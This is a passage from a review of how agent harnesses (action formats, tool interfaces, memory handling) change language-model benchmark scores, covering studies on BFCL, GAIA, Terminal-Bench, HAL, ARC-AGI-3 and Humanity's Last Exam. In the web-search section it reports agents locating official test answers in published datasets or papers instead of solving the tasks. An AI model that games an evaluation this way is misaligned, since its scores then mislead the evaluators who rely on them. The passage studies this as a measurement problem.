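Designers also choose how much a model can do in one action. Usually, each action is a single call or a few independent ones. Some harnesses instead let the model write a short program that makes many calls and passes values between them. Patel and colleagues compared these approaches with 14 models on 309 BFCL tasks. The script did at least as well for 11 of the models, but the size and direction of the effect varied:

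| Model | JSON calls | One script |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |

The last two models, along with GPT-4o, often wrote the code for a line break as literal characters, so any script longer than one line failed. Because the benchmark rejects failed scripts, much of their loss comes from one formatting error that a repair rule might have fixed.

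Scripts helped most on tasks with many calls, with an advantage of 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more dependent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 also began to leave out calls when it had to make more than about 70 at once in JSON, but it could make 100 from a script. The tools in these scripts only returned the arguments they received, so the model had to work out intermediate results itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about writing long sequences of calls than about using what real tools return.

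Du and colleagues tested larger actions with working tools. Their system, HyperTool, lets a model combine several calls in a block of code and returns only the final result. It raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of real tools, from 9.9% to 33.3%, but they had also trained the model to use such blocks. CodeAct, an earlier method in which the agent acts by writing code, reached 20.9% without extra training, so the gain may come partly from the larger actions and partly from the training.

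Combining calls into one block saves context, but the model can't change its plan partway through. If the first search returns the wrong company, the remaining calls may all use the wrong name. Du and colleagues therefore tell the model to combine steps only when it can predict how they will fit together, and to return to single calls when a result might change the plan.

An action can also specify too little. In *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), models proposed experiments to find which part of an AI system had caused an improvement. In one version, the parser kept only the action's name, and a fixed program chose which parts to remove and how many times to repeat the test. In another, the model had to specify these details itself. The score compared the proposed experiment's information gain per unit of cost with that of the best experiment within the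 budget.

When the parser kept only the action's name, two models, each run at two reasoning settings, scored exactly 13.4% in all four cases, because the same program filled in the same details every time. With complete designs, their scores ranged from 53.3% to 76.9%. The first version therefore could not measure differences in how well the models designed experiments.

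## One model in several harnesses, in experiments and on public leaderboards

The harness includes the view, the visible history, the schema and the parser, so replacing the whole harness changes many of these at once. The swap can show how different a model's published score might have been with someone else's harness, but not which change mattered.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the second, with three attempts per question. The first harness was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model played three roles: a planner divided up the task, an actor used tools to work on the parts, and a rater checked progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan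 without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses. A fault in handling fetched web pages ended some of the Claude models' attempts, so level 2 appears twice.

| Model | Level 1, lost attempts left out | Level 2, lost attempts left out | Level 2, lost attempts counted as wrong |
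|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest change was for Claude Opus 4.7 on level 2, from 56% in the ReAct loop to 84% with three roles. This 28-point difference assumes that the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. They might have succeeded less often, because the fault occurred only when the agent fetched web pages, and those questions may have been harder. If every lost attempt counts as wrong, the difference is 14 points.

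Starace also tested whether harness and model interact, meaning that a change of harness affects some models more than others. The test compared a statistical model in which each harness has the same effect on every language model with one in which the effects can differ. The second fitted far better, and an improvement that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if there were no interaction.

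Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. The Claude models fit this prediction on level 1, where the gap between harnesses shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not on level 2. On level 2, the three-role harness clearly beat the ReAct loop for the Claude models when the lost attempts are excluded, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5.

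The gap between the best and worst harness exaggerates small effects because it can't be negative. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap among three equally good harnesses would still average 3.4 points, so GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points could be mostly noise.

The ReAct harness also differed in its tools, with a full web browser instead of the others' search tool and no text editor. Opus's 28 points therefore combine the effects of the loop and the tools. The other two harnesses had identical tools, and in Starace's analysis they helped Opus by almost the same amount. The benefit could have come from the tools or from their shared planning step. Gemini's results are better evidence that structure matters when the tools are the same. Gemini answered 86.0% of the level 2 questions correctly with a plan followed by execution, and 75.2% with three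 roles.

### Similar pass rates, different costs

Harnesses can differ much more in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

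Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the pass rate. If a fifth of outcomes changed between identical runs, as in the database study, two runs in the same harness would typically differ by about 6 percentage points. The difference in token use could also affect pass rates on a benchmark with a tight token budget, because the harness that uses more tokens would run out first.

Each harness had typical failures that appeared with both models. Runs in Goose failed mostly because of reasoning errors. Runs in OpenHands-SDK usually had problems checking the work or reached the turn limit, and runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. A developer who saw only one harness could easily have mistaken its typical failure for a weakness of the model.

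Small samples can make harness effects look larger than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared the four harnesses that come with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, using 15 retail tasks for each combination of model and harness. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40.0% to 66.7%, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged harness, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. The ReAct harness came last for all three models in the study, which is somewhat better evidence of a real effect. If the order were random for each model, there would be about a 6% chance of the same harness coming last for all three.

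*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, gives a firmer estimate. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to DSH raised its average score by 11.0 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Switching models within a harness changed the score by only 5.1 or 6.0 points. Timeouts explain little of the harness effect, which was still 8.6 points when runs that timed out were excluded.

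This doesn't establish that harnesses generally matter more than models. The two model comparisons were of HY4 with its sibling HY4 Flash and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Replacing HY4 with a much weaker model would have made a larger difference.

### The same tools through two interfaces

A harness can offer a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as a function with a schema, or as a command that the model types into a terminal. *MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale, compared MCP with terminal commands on 50 long tasks in two simulated businesses. The researchers generated the commands from the MCP schemas, so both interfaces gave access to the same operations on the same servers. A language model graded each run against a list of criteria.

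Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better with one interface than the other, but which one depended on the environment. In the larger business, which had more than 30,000 records, its success rate was 8.5% with MCP and 17.7% with the command line. In the smaller one, which had about 2,000 records, it was 11.8% with MCP and 7.3% with the command line. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well with either interface.

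GPT-5.4 showed the same contrast within a single model. With reasoning turned off, it met roughly 9% more of the criteria through the command line than through MCP. With reasoning on, the gap almost disappeared. Hou and colleagues attribute this to errors in how the model constructed queries. Without reasoning, the command line reduced the rate of these errors from 36% to 23%. Turning on reasoning reduced the rate to 16% even with MCP, leaving fewer errors for the command line to prevent.

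This may help explain why Starace did not find that harness effects declined steadily as models got stronger. Starace turned reasoning off for all five models, which could have made even the strong ones more sensitive to the harness. Starace's harnesses also differed in their tools, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only how the model accessed its tools.

The newer models scored similarly low with both interfaces. Dividing the average cost of a run by the cost of a solved task gives success rates of 15% with MCP and 14% with the command line for Opus 4.8, and 14% and 16% for GPT-5.5. Most failures evidently had causes that neither interface could fix, and Hou and colleagues blame planning and incomplete searches.

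The costs still differed: MCP was cheaper for Opus 4.8, at $18.90 per solved task against $25.10 with the command line, but the command line was cheaper for GPT-5.5, at $12.80 against $25.20 with MCP. Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves long tool outputs to files. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which sends them to the model again with later calls, so MCP's long outputs became expensive. The result of even a controlled comparison of interfaces can therefore depend on the rest of the harness.

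### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The experiments described so far each used one benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Their leaderboard, HAL, uses the same evaluation software for every benchmark to hand out tasks, track costs and store transcripts, but different agent harnesses can plug into it. In earlier work, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness.

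Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software problems. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least as uneven as the one on CORE-Bench Hard would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as that on SWE-bench Verified Mini less than 1% of the time. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

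On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Choosing either harness as the standard would therefore have favoured one developer's models.

Kapoor and colleagues also use this benchmark to show how much harnesses affect cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, and their scores were within two points of each other. But the model and the harness both changed, so the ninefold difference can't be attributed to the harness alone.

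The transcripts showed that some failures came from the harness. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, instructs agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the harness instructed them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores. A harness supplied with τ-bench included examples from the test in its prompt, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results from that harness.

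### How much of a score belongs to the model

Researchers have tried to summarise such comparisons by calculating how much of the variation in scores comes from models and how much from harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. If *p* is the probability that an agent solves a task, then:

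log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + *γ* + *δ* − *b*

Here *μ* is the model's contribution, *γ* is the harness's contribution and *b* is the difficulty of the task. *δ* is specific to the pair of model and harness, and is positive when the two work better together than their separate contributions would predict. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50%.

Bulut estimated how much *μ*, *γ* and *δ* vary across runs on two public leaderboards for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the table, the overlapping runs are the subset in which every model appears in at least two harnesses and every harness has at least two models.

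| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, overlapping runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. If that harness has also run only one model, the data can't show whether a good score comes from the model or the harness. The overlapping runs solve this problem, but SWE-bench Verified has few of them, and its harness share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

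Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed HAL's data and reached the opposite conclusion, that harnesses explained more of the variation than models did. Unlike the earlier analysis, however, theirs first accounted for the benchmark and the cost of each run, so they compared performance at a given price. Stronger models often cost more, so holding the price constant removes part of their advantage, while a harness that wastes tokens looks worse. Most of HAL's harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's.

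The result also depends on which models are tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the variances behind the third row are 2.40 for the model, 0.22 for the harness and 0.10 for the model-harness pair. If the same harnesses were tested only with models of similar strength, and the model variance were a tenth as large, the model's share would fall from 88% to 0.24 / 0.56, or 43%, although the harnesses would affect scores no more than before. This probably helps explain why the harness mattered so much in *DeltaScience*, which compared fairly similar models.

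Definitions of the harness's share also differ. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, includes the interaction between model and harness, while Bulut reports it separately. Including the interaction would raise the harness's share in the second row of the table from 14% to 19%.

A harness can account for a small share of the variance and still have a large effect on an individual score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harness term has a standard deviation of √0.22, or about 0.47. If a model solves a task half the time in an average harness, a harness one standard deviation better raises its chance to 62%.

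Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the analysis. For SWE-bench runs whose model and harness each appeared elsewhere but never together, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the harness didn't help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the harness helped a little, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

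Public data can contain mistakes that look like harness effects. One SWE-bench submission reported a score of 69.6%, but its result file marked every task as unsolved. Another file had a similar fault. If Bulut had kept these two runs, the estimated variance of the pair term would have risen from 0.29 to 1.67.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, publishes results from two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations. ARC Prize describes a difference in the visible history but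 none in the tools.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports one model's scores in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. The cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars, is in brackets.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
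| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

In the Standard harness, lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to medium cut the score by 24 points. It also nearly doubled the cost, because the model needed more actions. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That run presumably had little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Running the adapter with only one of its two features would test this.

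OpenAI had already objected to the official harness when it tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the harness held the model back by discarding its reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of a long conversation. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, as OpenAI's products do. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to the technology site Noqta. The gain is consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent did worse after losing its old reasoning unless it had already recorded the results elsewhere.

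Reports of these scores often mixed harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in the official harness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for the new model, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. TNW later corrected its own coverage, pointing out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. A closer comparison is GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

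The choice of harness can also decide which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the harness, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra therefore leads by about two points in *Results* but trails by nearly nine in the Standard harness.

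In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what will be worth remembering and write it down, which is a useful ability in itself. The Provider Adapter handles much of this for the model and is closer to how developers deploy their models. However, its scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the best models. The best score rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra by 0.1 points in the adapter and by 7.6 points in the Standard harness.

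### Humanity's Last Exam and web search

Settings for Humanity's Last Exam differ mainly in the tools they give the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced the exam, the best model scored 8% without tools.

The increase of 66 points combines almost two years of progress in models with the effect of the tools and their harness. Separating the two requires the newer model's score on the same questions without tools, which is missing. If that score were 60%, for example, 52 of the 66 points would come from the change of model and 14 from the tools and harness. If it were 40%, the split would be 32 and 34.

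An agent with web search may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. Looking up a fact in a research paper is a legitimate use of search, but the final answer looks the same if the agent read a published copy of the test, which is not legitimate. In HAL's transcripts, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent located the official answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, or in a paper on a preprint server.

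The effect on a score depends on how often this happens and on how good the model is. Let *a* be the share of questions the model would get right without finding any official answers, and *c* the share for which it finds one. If the two are unrelated, the observed score is:

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a model finds the official answer to 5% of the questions. The leak adds 1.4 points if the model would otherwise score 72%, and 4.6 points if it would otherwise score 8%. Leaks of this size could change the order of two models with close scores, but they could not raise a score from 8% to 74%.

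Evaluators can block the sites that host the test, but those sites also hold research an expert would want to consult. Evaluators can also mark an attempt wrong if its transcript includes a page containing the questions, as Sugiura and colleagues did with the Japanese finance exams. Neither method deals with answers the model memorised in training, which can raise scores both with and without tools.

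### One harness, the best harness or the pair

Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the shared harness behind UniACE, argue that a comparison of models has to hold everything but the model constant. They liken a shared harness to a wind tunnel, which keeps the airflow the same so that engineers can measure each wing's contribution, though it doesn't reproduce a real flight. Their standard would have numbered versions, and scores would be compared only within a version. They reject products such as Claude Code as the standard because developers tune these to their own models. A competitor's score in such a harness would mainly reflect how well its model tolerates software designed for another.

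A harness built by a neutral party can still suit some models better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that a shift shared by every model cancels out when evaluators compare models under the same conditions, but Bulut's pair term does not. On GAIA's second level, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by about 13 points when both ran in the ReAct loop. The lead was about 2 points when each model ran in its best harness and lost attempts were excluded.

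An alternative is to let each model use the harness that suits it. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running every model in several harnesses and taking the best result when the aim is to measure the most a system can do. When the aim is to predict performance in normal use, they would fix the harness to the one people will use. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts different settings for different developers within limits. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" and considers it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

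The best of several scores depends on luck and the number of harnesses tried, as well as on the model's ability. If a model is equally good in every harness and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three scores will be 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of ten will be 4.6 points too high. A developer who can afford more trials would therefore get a better score from the same model. Rerunning the best-scoring harness and reporting only the new result would remove this bias.

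Others want to stop attributing scores to models alone. *DeltaScience* says the unit of evaluation must be a versioned model together with its harness, and Vats and Golev consider the model's name an incomplete unit of evaluation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It argues that readers interpret such scores in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of progress on the benchmark, or as a property of the whole agent.

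Reporting the model and harness as a pair avoids a false claim about the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use that model in a different harness. Bulut suggests running every new model in one reference harness, and a few strong models in every new harness. With 20 models and 10 harnesses, testing every combination would take 200 evaluations. Running all 20 models in the reference harness and three of them in the other nine would take 47. The remaining 153 scores would have to be predicted, and on the leaderboards Bulut studied, such predictions were off by 4 to 7 points on average.
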